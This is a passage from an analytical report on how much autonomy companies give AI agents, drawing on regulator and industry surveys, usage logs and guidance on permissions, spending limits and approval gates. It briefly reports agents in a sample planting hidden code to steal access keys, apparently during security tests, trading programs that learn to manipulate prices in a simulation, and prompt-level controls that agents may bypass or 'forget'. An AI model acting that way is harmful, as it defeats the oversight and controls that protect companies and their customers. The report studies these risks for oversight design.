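The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulate UK financial companies, have run such a survey. Their earlier one, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), had a better question than most current surveys. The regulators asked 118 companies how far their AI systems made decisions automatically, and reported the results as shares of use cases (individual applications of AI). Large UK banks had a median of 39 use cases. In a survey with one answer per company, a bank where one of 39 use cases made decisions alone could be counted as autonomous or cautious, depending on which use cases the respondent had in mind.

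Some automated decision-making took place in 55% of the use cases, and 2% of all use cases were fully autonomous. The share that were semi-autonomous, leaving critical or ambiguous decisions to a person, is unclear. The Bank of England gives it as "24% of those", which could mean 24% of the 55% (about 13% of all use cases) or 24% of all use cases. The caption of the matching chart describes the percentages as shares of firms, not use cases.

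Few of these systems were agents in today's sense. Large general-purpose models accounted for 17% of use cases. The most common technique, at 32%, was gradient boosting, which typically produces a prediction or score from a table of data. Many of the automated decisions may have resembled triggering or blocking a payment by applying a fixed rule to a fraud score.

The regulators published a successor in October 2026, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which includes direct questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 companies responded and 105 of them completed the full survey, which included detailed questions on agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year. A company could report several kinds of use. The last column of the table gives the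 nearest of the four grades.

| Kind of use in the 2026 survey | Share of companies | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | 80% | Insight-only or drafting |
| Executing actions within predefined rules | 46% | Acting alone within set limits, unless the rules require approval |
| Conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% | Acting after approval for some actions and alone for others |
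| Broad autonomy, with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | Acting alone |

News reports emphasise the 2% of companies that give agents high autonomy, but that figure is misleading on its own. An agent that pays every invoice under £500 if it matches the purchase order is acting within predefined rules, so it belongs to the 46%, even if nobody looks at the individual payments. Between 46% and 70% of companies let at least one agent carry out actions. The share is 46% if every company that gave either of the other two answers about execution also gave the predefined-rules answer, and 70% if no company gave more than one of the three. Someone who read only that 80% had agents and 2% gave them high autonomy, the two figures in 凤凰网财经's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report, might conclude that almost no companies let agents act.

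Companies let agents take many actions, but few that move money or directly affect customers. The most common agents were for coding and general office productivity. Only 16% of companies used agents to send automated messages to customers, or 34% including planned deployments. No more than 9% expected to have agents executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers, even counting plans for the coming year.

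The 2% in 2024 was a share of use cases for any kind of AI, while the 2% in 2026 was a share of companies, or about two of the 105. The two surveys therefore don't show that autonomy stayed at the same level. For example, if 100 companies had ten use cases each, 20 fully autonomous ones would make up 2% of use cases, but they could belong to as few as two companies or as many as 20.

Companies also knew they were answering their regulators. Executives in a commercial survey may feel pressure to seem advanced, but a bank might prefer its regulator to see it as careful. The regulators present the results as evidence about the companies that took part.

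Nearly half of these companies allow execution, so wording cannot be the only reason that PYMNTS found so little of it. Financial companies may delegate more than wholesalers and builders do. The way the surveys count also matters, because PYMNTS appears to give each company a single level of access, whereas the UK survey let a company report every kind of use. A company with 20 agents that look things up and one that updates records would count towards execution in the UK survey, but its technology chief might well have told PYMNTS that its agents had look-up access.

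### Full autonomy and unreviewed changes

In May and June 2025, the research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 IT application leaders, the managers in charge of a company's business software. Their organisations had at least 250 full-time employees and were in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. Of these organisations, 75% were piloting or deploying some form of agent or had already deployed one. Only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents, which Gartner defines as goal-driven tools that need no human oversight.

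The real gap is wider than the difference between these two percentages, because only the 15% includes companies that were just considering such agents. The share that had deployed fully autonomous agents must have been below 15%, perhaps far below. But both figures are 18 months old, and agents have become much more capable since then.

IBM's more recent figures are less precise. From April to June 2026, IBM and the forecasting firm Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 senior executives responsible for AI in 33 countries and regions. According to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions*, 48% said that agents could start and complete tasks spanning workflows. That description would fit an agent that assembles a report from three departments' data as well as one that orders stock, receives the invoice and pays it, even if the agent waits for approval along the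 way. The figure therefore measures how much of a process agents can cover, with little indication of what they may change.

In the same survey, 75% said that governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action. These delays may have been needless or justified. EconoTimes also reports that 73% of organisations had identified which decisions need human oversight, but only 61% had clearly defined decision rights for AI and applied them consistently. At least 12% had therefore done the first but not the second. Some of the delays may come from having to work out case by case who, or what, can decide. IBM sells AI software and consulting, so it has an interest in presenting governance as a problem that companies need help to solve.

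On the narrower question of changes to live computer systems, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a survey by VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, in which 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents allowed certain changes to go live based on automated tests alone, or were preparing to do so within a year. The figure was 75% a month earlier, in July 2026.

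The 56% combines current practice with plans. In August, 32% already allowed such changes, for specific low-risk agents or types of change, and another 24% were building towards it. Another 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, compared with 20% in July. Of all 140 August respondents, including those without autonomous agents, only 27% already let an agent release a change that no person had reviewed.

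The two samples are not comparable enough to show that companies changed their policies. Both consisted of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and the August respondents were a separate group of people. Plumb notes that 53% of the August respondents made the final decision on buying AI, up from 44% in July. Decision-makers were more permissive than other respondents in both months, so their larger share should have raised the August figure and cannot explain the fall. Among decision-makers alone, the figure fell from 88% to 61%.

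Another result from the same surveys is a better reason for doubt. Use of OpenAI's own tools for testing AI systems rose from 31% in July to 59% in August. The August survey probably reached different companies, since use is unlikely to have nearly doubled across the market in a month. If so, the same difference could account for much of the fall from 75% to 56%. Plumb calls the rise in companies keeping human approval statistically significant, but a significance test accounts only for chance differences between random samples, not for differences in who chooses to answer.

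### Why companies hold back

Lack of trust is the reason that appears most directly in these surveys. In Gartner's survey, only 19% of IT leaders had high or complete trust in their vendor's protection against hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. The survey also found that 74% saw agents as a new way for attackers to get in, and only 13% strongly agreed that they had the right governance structures to manage agents. All three concerns matter more when an agent can act than when it only provides analysis.

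In VentureBeat's August survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test AI systems before release said that, at least once in the previous year, an agent or other language-model feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers saw. This is a good reason not to release a change on test results alone. The figure doesn't measure how often changes fail, because a company with one failure in 500 changes would count the same as a company with 50 failures. It also doesn't show that a human reviewer would have caught the problem. Still, when Plumb's respondents chose the one area of reliability spending that would grow most over the next year, the most common choice was human review (30%), followed by tools for monitoring live systems (26%).

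In finance, part of the concern is what many agents might do at once. 凤凰网财经, relaying a Financial Times report, says the banks JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs and the investment firms Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions on its own. It also describes a simulation at the Wharton business school in which trading programs that never communicated could gradually come to manipulate prices by reacting to each other's trades. This kind of risk exists only if the programs can trade. If they only recommended trades, the people placing them would slow the reactions and might notice the pattern, unless they followed every recommendation.

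The FCA's *The Mills Review*, a 2026 study of AI's future in financial services, argues that as AI moves from recommending to acting, the risks shift from harm within one company towards harm across the whole system. Reliance on the same suppliers adds to this risk. Companies also have a good reason to limit what a system may do if they cannot inspect it. 凤凰网财经 reports that in the UK regulators' 2026 survey, only 24% of companies said they understood their third-party AI systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on assurances from the supplier.

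These surveys report both restrictions and worries, but they do not test whether the worries caused the restrictions. A company may also limit its agents to looking up information because connecting them to old accounting software is expensive, or because nobody has asked for more.

### The case for letting agents act

The simplest argument for letting agents act is speed. If a system only recommends payments, they go out no faster than a clerk can enter them, and invoices that an agent could pay overnight or at weekends wait until the clerk is back at work.

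Genpact, which sells such systems, argues that the gain depends on handing over whole processes. Its technology chief, Sanjeev Vohra, gives the example of paying a supplier in Mills's Newsweek article, *Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment*. One department raises the order, someone else confirms that the goods have arrived, and finance checks the documents before it pays. Automating one step may make one department faster, but the payment still waits at each handover. Vohra recommends examining the process from end to end and deciding where agents can do the work and where people need to step in.

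As evidence, Genpact cites its own operations, where it reports having 180 agents in production. In one of its legal entities, it says, about 40% of accounting entries go through without manual intervention. It also says it has saved tens of millions of dollars by redesigning its operations around agents and through related simplification. Genpact sells the product it is reporting on, and it does not separate the savings from agents acting from those due to simpler processes.

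Another of Vohra's examples suggests that action may not be essential. A life sciences company first gave its scientists individual AI tools, but after a year its time to market had not improved as much as it wanted. It then built a shared agent that uses knowledge from about 10,000 existing procedures to help scientists design experimental methods, and it redesigned the work around that agent. The agent mainly supplies analysis and drafts, and nothing in Mills's description indicates that it runs the experiments.

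Companies can also easily overestimate the gain from removing a person when the system has already done most of the work. Suppose a clerk whose time costs £24 an hour takes two minutes to approve a prepared payment. Removing the approval saves 80p. If the clerk's check stops one wrong payment in every 1,000, and each would have cost the company £500, the check is worth 50p per payment and the company gains 30p by dropping it. If the check stops two in every 1,000, it is worth £1 and the company should keep it. So it makes sense to delegate small, routine, recoverable payments first and to keep a person on the large ones, much as the UK financial companies have done.

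### Evidence on returns

Survey evidence on returns is mixed and covers AI as a whole. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of respondents said that AI had contributed at least something to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025. Agents spread over the same year, but the survey could hardly have detected any profit they added, so the flat figure doesn't show that they had no effect.

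The 13-percentage-point rise in agents occurred only at large companies, which supplied a little over a third of the respondents, so it amounts to less than five points of the whole sample. Some of the companies behind the rise must already have reported a contribution from AI, so further gains there could not raise the 37%. If 63% of the companies behind the rise had reported no contribution, and agents then produced one at half of these, the overall figure would rise by only about 1.5 points. Chance variation between two surveys of this size could easily hide that increase. The 37% also counts a company whose gains have tripled the same as one whose gains have stayed small.

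Tinkoff and colleagues also asked respondents about costs in each business function where their companies use AI. Respondents reported savings most often in supply chain management (41%), service operations (38%) and manufacturing (37%). Agents, however, are most common in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. Only 28% reported savings in IT and 25% in knowledge management, the lowest share of any function. This is weak evidence against agents, because the functions differ in many other ways. For example, savings are easier to measure in a factory, which can track the cost of each part, than in knowledge management, since few companies know what it costs to find a document.

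In Genpact's survey, an average of 49% of the AI initiatives funded over the previous two years had delivered their expected business value. As Mills notes, these are the executives' own assessments. The result also depends on what they expected, since an ambitious project can miss its target and still earn more than a modest one that meets its own. Only 15% of the executives said their organisation had fully connected its AI investments to specific lines of profit and loss, so many of the others were probably estimating. The most common obstacle, which 46% reported, was difficulty putting the time AI saved to use.

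This obstacle affects agents and analysis tools alike. If an agent saves each of five clerks an hour a day and the company keeps all five on the same hours and the same work, its wage bill does not change. The company gains only if the clerks use the time for something else of value, or if it needs fewer clerks. The 49% covers AI initiatives of every kind, so it cannot serve as a success rate for agents. Genpact's lead author told Mills that even the "agents in production" in the survey could include chatbots and copilots, which assist a person at work.

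IBM's survey compares groups of companies but does not isolate the effect of letting agents act either. In the group that IBM classified as high-impact, executives said that 63% of AI projects produced measurable business results, compared with 43% in the other companies. Of the high-impact group, 96% stopped or cut back initiatives that failed to deliver, compared with 46% of the others. Cancelling failures could itself raise the reported success rate if executives were thinking mainly of their surviving projects. EconoTimes notes that IBM found associations between management practices and results but did not establish that the practices caused the results.

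The broadest survey, which also found the smallest effect, is *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026). It covered nearly 6,000 senior executives at companies in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. While 69% of the companies actively used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own company over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. The paper appeared in February 2026, so most of the period it covers came before agents were widely available.

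None of these surveys measures the difference in return between agents that act and systems that only provide analysis. A company could measure it by randomly assigning similar invoices to two versions of one system, one that drafts payments for a clerk to make and one that makes them itself, and then comparing staff time, payment dates and money lost to errors. Comparing companies with and without agents is a poor substitute, because those with agents tend to be larger and to use more AI of every kind.

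## What usage records and developers reveal about agents at work

When executives answer a survey, they report what they believe their company's agents do. AI model providers can observe some of this activity directly, because an agent's tool calls leave records on their servers. A finance director may not know that an agent emailed 300 suppliers last week, but the provider's log will contain every request to send an email. The log usually won't show why the company gave the agent an email account, or whether a clerk read the messages before they went out. The agent's developers can explain both, but each knows only a few systems, and researchers hear only from those who are willing and allowed to talk.

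A supplier also sees only its own models. Of the 22 deployed agents reported to Pan and colleagues in 2025, 59% combined several models. If an agent's models come from different suppliers, no single supplier's log covers all of its work.

### Anthropic's sample of tool calls

Anthropic's February 2026 study gives the broadest view of what agents do across different companies. It uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the software of thousands of customers in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude scored each call for risk and autonomy, based on the call and the instructions and conversation around it. A risk score of 1 means an error would have no consequences, and 10 means it could do substantial harm.

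About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

The 73% is an upper bound on the human involvement that Claude could see. Anthropic's staff checked a selection of the labels and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but that it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, users write the messages that a moderation agent checks, but they don't direct the agent. At least 27% of the calls, or about 270,000, therefore had no visible human involvement.

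The data may also undercount human checks, because a customer's own software may hold an agent's work for review after the call, where Anthropic cannot see it. If an agent saves a payment order as pending and a clerk submits it the next morning, the call record could look as if the agent had worked alone. Anthropic has no estimate of how often this happens, so the true share of calls with some human check could be above or below 73%.

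Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. One reason Anthropic suggests is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Another is that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give an agent more freedom.

The highest scores are hard to interpret because Anthropic cannot tell real work from tests. The actions with the highest published average risk score, 6.0, involved planting hidden code to steal access keys, and Anthropic believes many of these cases were security evaluations. Agents trading cryptocurrency scored 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, but the trades may never have taken place. To protect privacy, Anthropic also dropped any group of similar actions with too few calls or customers, so a dangerous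 use at a single company would not appear among the groups.

All these labels depend on a model's reading of the context. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), written for a later project, warns that Claude will make a judgement about every conversation if the question requires one, even when the conversation contains little evidence. The February study reduced this problem by allowing answers such as "not inferable".

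### Calls, deployments and harm

About 8,000 of the 998,481 sampled calls (0.8%) were irreversible actions. Anthropic does not give its total traffic, so the number across all its customers is unknown, though it must be larger.

The 0.8% is the share of calls that are irreversible, not the share of agents that take irreversible actions. Suppose the manufacturer from the packaging dispute has two agents. One fixes software and makes 244 calls in a day, all of them to read files, edit them or run tests. The other handles the supplier's invoice in six calls, two of which, the payment and the email, cannot be fully undone. Only 2 of the 250 calls, or 0.8%, are irreversible, but half of the company's agents took an irreversible action that day.

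Potential harm is different again, because it depends on how often each kind of call goes wrong and what an error costs:

Expected loss = number of calls × chance of an error × cost of an error

Suppose agents make 10,000 calls, 80 of them irreversible, and 1% of each kind go wrong. If an error in a reversible call costs £1 to correct and an error in an irreversible call costs £5,000, the expected losses are about £99 and £4,000 respectively. The irreversible calls make up 0.8% of the calls but account for 98% of the expected loss. These costs are invented, and the real difference could be much smaller. Many irreversible actions are harmless, such as emailing a customer to thank them. Reversible actions can also do lasting damage, for example if an agent enters the wrong bank details for a supplier and the company makes three payments before anyone corrects them.

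Sampling by call also gives more weight to agents that work in many small steps, as Anthropic acknowledges. *AgentLogs*, a dataset published in August 2026, contains about 28.5 million tool calls by coding agents on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. Its sessions average 45.6 calls each. If a company's agents completed equal numbers of these coding sessions and invoices, and each invoice took six calls, coding would account for 88% of the calls.

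Anthropic's finding that nearly half of agent activity is in software is based on counting calls. The headline of The Decoder's news report on the February study, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, overstates this finding. Pan and colleagues counted deployed agents instead and found a much more even spread. Of 69 systems in their 2025 survey, 48% served technology, 44% finance and banking, and 42% corporate services, with some systems in more than one category. Their sample was not representative either, but agents that make few calls could be common in finance and hardly show up in Anthropic's data.

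### Approval and interruption in Claude Code

Anthropic can follow whole sessions of its own coding agent, Claude Code, not just single calls. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. Among people who signed up after 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

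Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. Anthropic measures interruptions per turn, the period from when Claude starts working until it stops. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted around 9%.

Anthropic concludes that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to step in later, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong. If this is right, requiring approval of every action would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. The increase in interruptions as users gain experience supports this conclusion, because users who had stopped paying attention would probably interrupt less.

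Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than correcting it. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or correct Claude. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% of cases, users already had enough help to continue by themselves, and in 5% they had changed their minds about what they wanted.

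The two trends also differ greatly in scale. A later Anthropic analysis found that a prompt set off about ten actions on average. At that rate, a user who approves each action makes about ten decisions per turn, while a user who interrupts 9% of turns steps in about once every 110 actions. The second user may be watching the other actions closely, but the log doesn't record that, and testing whether people notice mistakes this way requires experiments on reviewers.

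Anthropic acknowledges other possible explanations for the shift. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Because approval is the default, some of the shift may only reflect people finding the setting they prefer. Software is unusually easy to supervise, since a user can run the code and see whether it works, so lawyers or accountants may not change their habits in the same way.

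The curve may also reflect a selection effect. Anyone who signed up after 19 September and reached 750 sessions before the study appeared on 18 February must have averaged about five sessions a day. Users at the far end of the curve are therefore very heavy users, who may have trusted the agent more from the start. Anthropic would need to follow the same people over time to show how much experience itself changed their behaviour.

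Claude Code also stops on its own, and on complex tasks it asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, 35% of these stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, and 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting. The pauses give people a chance to intervene without having planned to. They help only if the model detects its own uncertainty, and Anthropic notes that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

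The median turn lasted around 45 seconds. The 99.9th-percentile duration, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic argues that models could already handle more independence than people gave them. Its own staff's use of Claude Code gives some support for this. From August to December 2025, the tool's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

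### What developers build

The developers in *Measuring Agents in Production* describe much more tightly controlled systems. From April to November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed the teams behind 20 agents, 14 in production and six in pilots, and ran an online survey that drew 306 valid responses. Their figures for "deployed agents" come from the 86 responses about systems that were in production or still being piloted.

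In 16 of the 20 case studies, developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, one agent helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It decides how to complete each stage but cannot add stages or change the goal. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only in a sealed test environment with automated checks on the results.

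Some of the agents could not change anything. One investigates faults in computer systems and writes bug reports for engineers, but it cannot alter the live systems. Another recommends fixes for engineers to carry out. Both are insight-only systems, although their developers call them agents.

The survey found the same caution. Of all the agents, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. In interviews, developers said they limited the steps because problems were complex, the model's plans varied between runs, and long runs were slow. Reliability was their main concern, and they accepted less capable agents in return for more control.

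These percentages come from few answers. Every question was optional, and only 60 respondents answered the one about steps, so the 68% is about 41 agents. In a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points. Another much-quoted result, that 74% relied on people to evaluate their agents, represents about 23 of 31 respondents. It includes checks by experts during development as well as checks on live output, so it does not mean that a person approved the actions of 74% of agents.

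The sample was also not random. The researchers first interviewed teams at large technology companies in their professional network and expanded from there. They distributed the survey through events and courses linked to the University of California, Berkeley, and on social media. Some companies' policies did not allow interviews. Failed agents are largely missing because the main results cover only systems that reached users. This could make tight control appear to explain success, when abandoned projects may have been just as tightly controlled. Pan and colleagues present their results as evidence of how developers approach deployment, and explicitly not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

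The interviews are most useful for explaining what logs cannot capture. If a log shows that an agent stopped after four steps, the agent could have finished, failed or reached a limit, and the developer knows which. The step limits may have changed since 2025, because a team that restricted an agent when its model was unreliable has less reason to do so with a better model.

### Coding agents in 2026

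Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures who makes the decisions, which neither of those studies did. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

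This division is less reassuring than it sounds, because execution decisions can cause damage. A user may decide to remove duplicate customers from a database and leave Claude to choose the command that deletes the records. The percentages count that choice the same as the choice of a file name. They also provide little information about approval, because when a user approves a command that Claude proposed, Claude still made the original choice.

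Users delegated more at a time when they seemed to know the task well. Each prompt from an apparent expert set off 12 actions, compared with about five from an apparent novice. The overall Claude Code average of about ten actions, which includes some chains of more than 100, is not equivalent to the ten-step threshold in Pan and colleagues' survey. That threshold divides agents by how many steps each runs before a person intervenes.

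The work also moved closer to live systems. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent mainly on operating software rose from 14% to 21%, while the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Operating software includes releasing and configuring it, which can affect customers immediately, and monitoring it, which may change nothing. Anthropic does not separate these activities and could not observe what happened to the work after a session ended.

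In *AgentLogs*, file operations made up 39.9% of tool calls and typed system commands another 37.4%. Both categories include reading and writing. Viewing a file and editing it, for example, both count as file operations. For more than three-quarters of the calls, then, the category does not show whether the agent changed anything. GitHub's Copilot produced 98.8% of the runs, so the dataset also mostly describes one product.

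*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analyses the use of Codex, an agent from a second supplier, OpenAI, up to 11 June 2026. Most of the researchers work at OpenAI or were its paid contractors. Of the people who had used ChatGPT or Codex on a business account in the previous 28 days, 17.3% had used Codex, yet it produced 63.3% of the text and code that these accounts generated with the two products. How dominant Codex appears therefore depends on whether a report counts users or output.

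The gap is just as wide within a profession. Codex produced 26.8% of the average engineer's output but 88.3% of all engineers' combined output, because a few heavy users generated so much with it. For legal staff, the two figures were 1.9% and 17.6%.

A product's name also doesn't show whether it acted. In the week before 11 June, 60.3% of Codex turns used an external tool, compared with 21.9% of ChatGPT turns. Counting all Codex use as delegated action would therefore include many purely conversational exchanges, while treating ChatGPT as a chatbot would miss some tool use. Even a web search counts as a tool call, and Johnston and colleagues note that tool use is only a rough sign of agency.

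People have begun to ask Codex for much larger pieces of work. In December 2025, 2.1% of users with individual rather than business accounts made at least one request that a model estimated would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, the share was 25.6%. The estimates are based on the requests alone, so they don't show whether Codex finished the work.

OpenAI's own staff are far ahead of its customers in running several agents at once. In the week before 11 June, 28.6% of staff had five or more Codex agents running at once at some point, whereas 67.4% of business users never ran two together. Johnston and colleagues warn that OpenAI is not a typical workplace, because its staff know the models well and have no limits on use. If other companies follow, one person will have to supervise several agents at once, and pausing to approve each action will become harder still.

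### Beyond coding

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute collected 177,436 publicly available tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. A model sorted them into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. This comes closer than any survey to separating analysis from action. Human experts agreed with the model's choice 81% of the time.

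Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. They made up only 36% of the available tools, so developers were choosing them disproportionately often. General-purpose tools that operate a web browser or a whole computer accounted for much of the rise.

The 65% is a share of installations, and Stein cautions that it may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. One download could lead to a million calls or none. Download figures were available for only about a fifth of the servers, the packages that contain the tools, and those figures leave out many of the ready-made connections in commercial chatbots. The action category is also broad. It includes tools for editing files and for controlling a browser, which an agent may use only to read. The 65% is consistent with Anthropic's finding that 0.8% of calls were irreversible, because agents can have tools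 for action and seldom use them for anything permanent.

Records from companies that sell other kinds of agent also suggest growth, though they are harder to interpret. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent and a search product, both from the AI company Perplexity, in sessions that began with nearly identical requests. The agent worked by itself for 26 minutes per session, and the search product for 33 seconds. That is a large difference in autonomy, but it doesn't show that the agent took more actions, since an agent can spend 26 minutes reading.

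Salesforce, which sells business software and agents, reported in April 2026 that the total number of separate tasks its agents had completed was growing by 15% a month, a rate that would multiply it by more than five in a year. Retail companies' agents completed many of these tasks, but each agent typically performed one or two kinds of action. Customers of the data company Databricks increased their use of workflows with several agents by 327% over four months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Databricks reports finds surge in AI agent adoption despite governance bottlenecks* (January 2026). New features for coordinating agents had just come out, and percentage increases from a low base can be very large. Neither growth rate measures how many of the tasks changed a company's records or needed approval.

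Outside researchers have also begun to study such records. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a pilot in which a Stanford University group analysed about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. More than half involved delegating a consequential task, one that affects other people or is hard to undo. Such delegation was most common when people wanted professional guidance, especially on legal or financial questions. Much of what the group called delegation was therefore advice that a person would still have to act on, and the stakes were high because of the subject. The sample contained no conversations from customers on Anthropic's business plans.

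Agents that start work without being asked by a person are the hardest to find in these studies. Anthropic excluded non-interactive use, which it calls a substantial share of activity, from its analysis of 400,000 sessions. Johnston and colleagues excluded batch scripts when they measured how long agents ran. An agent that pays invoices overnight could be missing from both studies. Its calls might appear in Anthropic's February sample, but Anthropic could not reliably link them as parts of one piece of work.

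*Adoption Telemetry* (2026), a paper on measuring companies' use of AI from their production systems, has the same gap because its method counts only uses that a person initiates. The paper proposes also recording the outcome of each piece of work, since an automatic process produces an outcome even when no person started the process. For the overnight agent, such a record might show how many invoices it paid and how many it passed to a clerk.

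## How companies restrict, approve and undo an agent's actions

When an agent asks to make a payment, the company's software checks which agent is asking, whether the agent may use this tool with these values, and whether a person has to approve. It then makes the payment and records it. A company can restrict the agent at any of these points.

Take the packaging supplier that billed £12,400 for boxes ordered at £12,000. The agent has decided to pay £12,000 and dispute the rest.

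### Identity and credentials

The payment software must first identify who is making a request. The quickest way to connect an agent is to give it an employee's login. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as a common pattern. If the agent uses the accounts clerk's login, its payments appear under the clerk's name, and the company can't block the agent without also locking out the clerk. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and linking these to the person or system that operates it.

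Reusing an account that belongs to other software causes similar trouble. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that a hurried team connects through an existing account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find that it has renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details. This could happen without any unusual failure, because the agent had far more access than its job needed and no named person was responsible for it.

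OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for delegating access, lets the clerk give an agent access without sharing a password. The clerk signs in to an authorisation server and agrees that the agent may read invoices. The server then issues a token, a piece of data that specifies what the agent may do and until when. The agent's software sends the token with each request, and the accounting system checks it before responding.

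Many companies instead use API keys, fixed codes that let one program call another. NIST warns that anyone who obtains such a key can use it, that it usually gives broad access, and that companies often leave keys unprotected in settings files and logs. If a contractor found a key in a week-old log and it was valid for a year, it would still open the payment system, whereas a ten-minute token would have expired. Some systems also bind a token to a secret that only the agent's software holds, so a copied token is useless by itself. In September, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting tokens.

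NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) described a possible NIST project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* and asked for comments. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as soliciting comments. ("SI", for super intelligence, has replaced "AI" in the project's name.) The project excludes models that work only from their training data and systems that only retrieve documents for a model to use, so its scope roughly matches the distinction between AI that acts and AI that only provides analysis.

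Booth and colleagues ask how to apply least privilege, the rule that an account should have only the access its task requires, to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. Part of the answer may be to grant permission for each transaction. NIST points to an extension of OAuth that allows much more specific requests. An agent could use it to request permission to pay £12,000 to one supplier, whereas an ordinary token might let it make payments in general.

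### The tool and the values it accepts

A company can give the agent direct access to its accounting database, or only a few narrow tools that hide the database. This choice determines which mistakes are possible. If the payment tool accepts any amount and any account number, and the model writes £120,000 instead of £12,000, the request is still valid, and so are the agent's identity and token.

A narrower tool would accept only the order number. The company's software would then look up the agreed price of £6.00, multiply it by the 2,000 boxes the warehouse recorded, and take the supplier's account number from its own records. The model could still choose the wrong order, but it could not invent an amount or a recipient. But the tool could not pay £12,400 even if the purchasing manager had agreed to the higher price by telephone, so someone in accounts would have to handle that case.

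OpenClaw is an open-source agent platform with permissive default settings. IMDA, the Singapore authority behind the governance framework for agents, advises companies using it to set up several agents with narrow, clearly defined rules instead of a single "all-powerful" agent. Each agent can then have its own tools and permissions. However, companies also have more accounts to track, and IMDA warns that they can lose central control as agents multiply.

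Spending limits restrict values too, but a limit on each payment does not limit the total. An agent that may pay up to £500 without approval could send as much as £150,000 if it wrongly paid 300 invoices overnight. The most it can lose before anyone looks is the smaller of two amounts:

number of payments × limit per payment

daily limit × days until someone checks

With a daily limit of £5,000, the same 300 mistakes could cost at most £5,000 by morning, or £15,000 if nobody checked for three days. The company should therefore set the daily limit and the schedule for checking the accounts together.

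### The approval gate

The £12,000 payment is above the £500 limit, so a person has to approve it first. A company could put this rule in the agent's instructions, but IMDA notes that controls of this kind "may be bypassed or 'forgotten'" and advises companies to enforce approval in the surrounding system where possible. The payment software would then refuse any request above £500 that lacked a recorded approval, whatever the model wrote.

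The approval also has to cover the exact amount and account. If the clerk approves £12,000 to the supplier's usual account and the account changes before the payment goes out, the software should void the approval, because the clerk didn't approve a payment to the new account.

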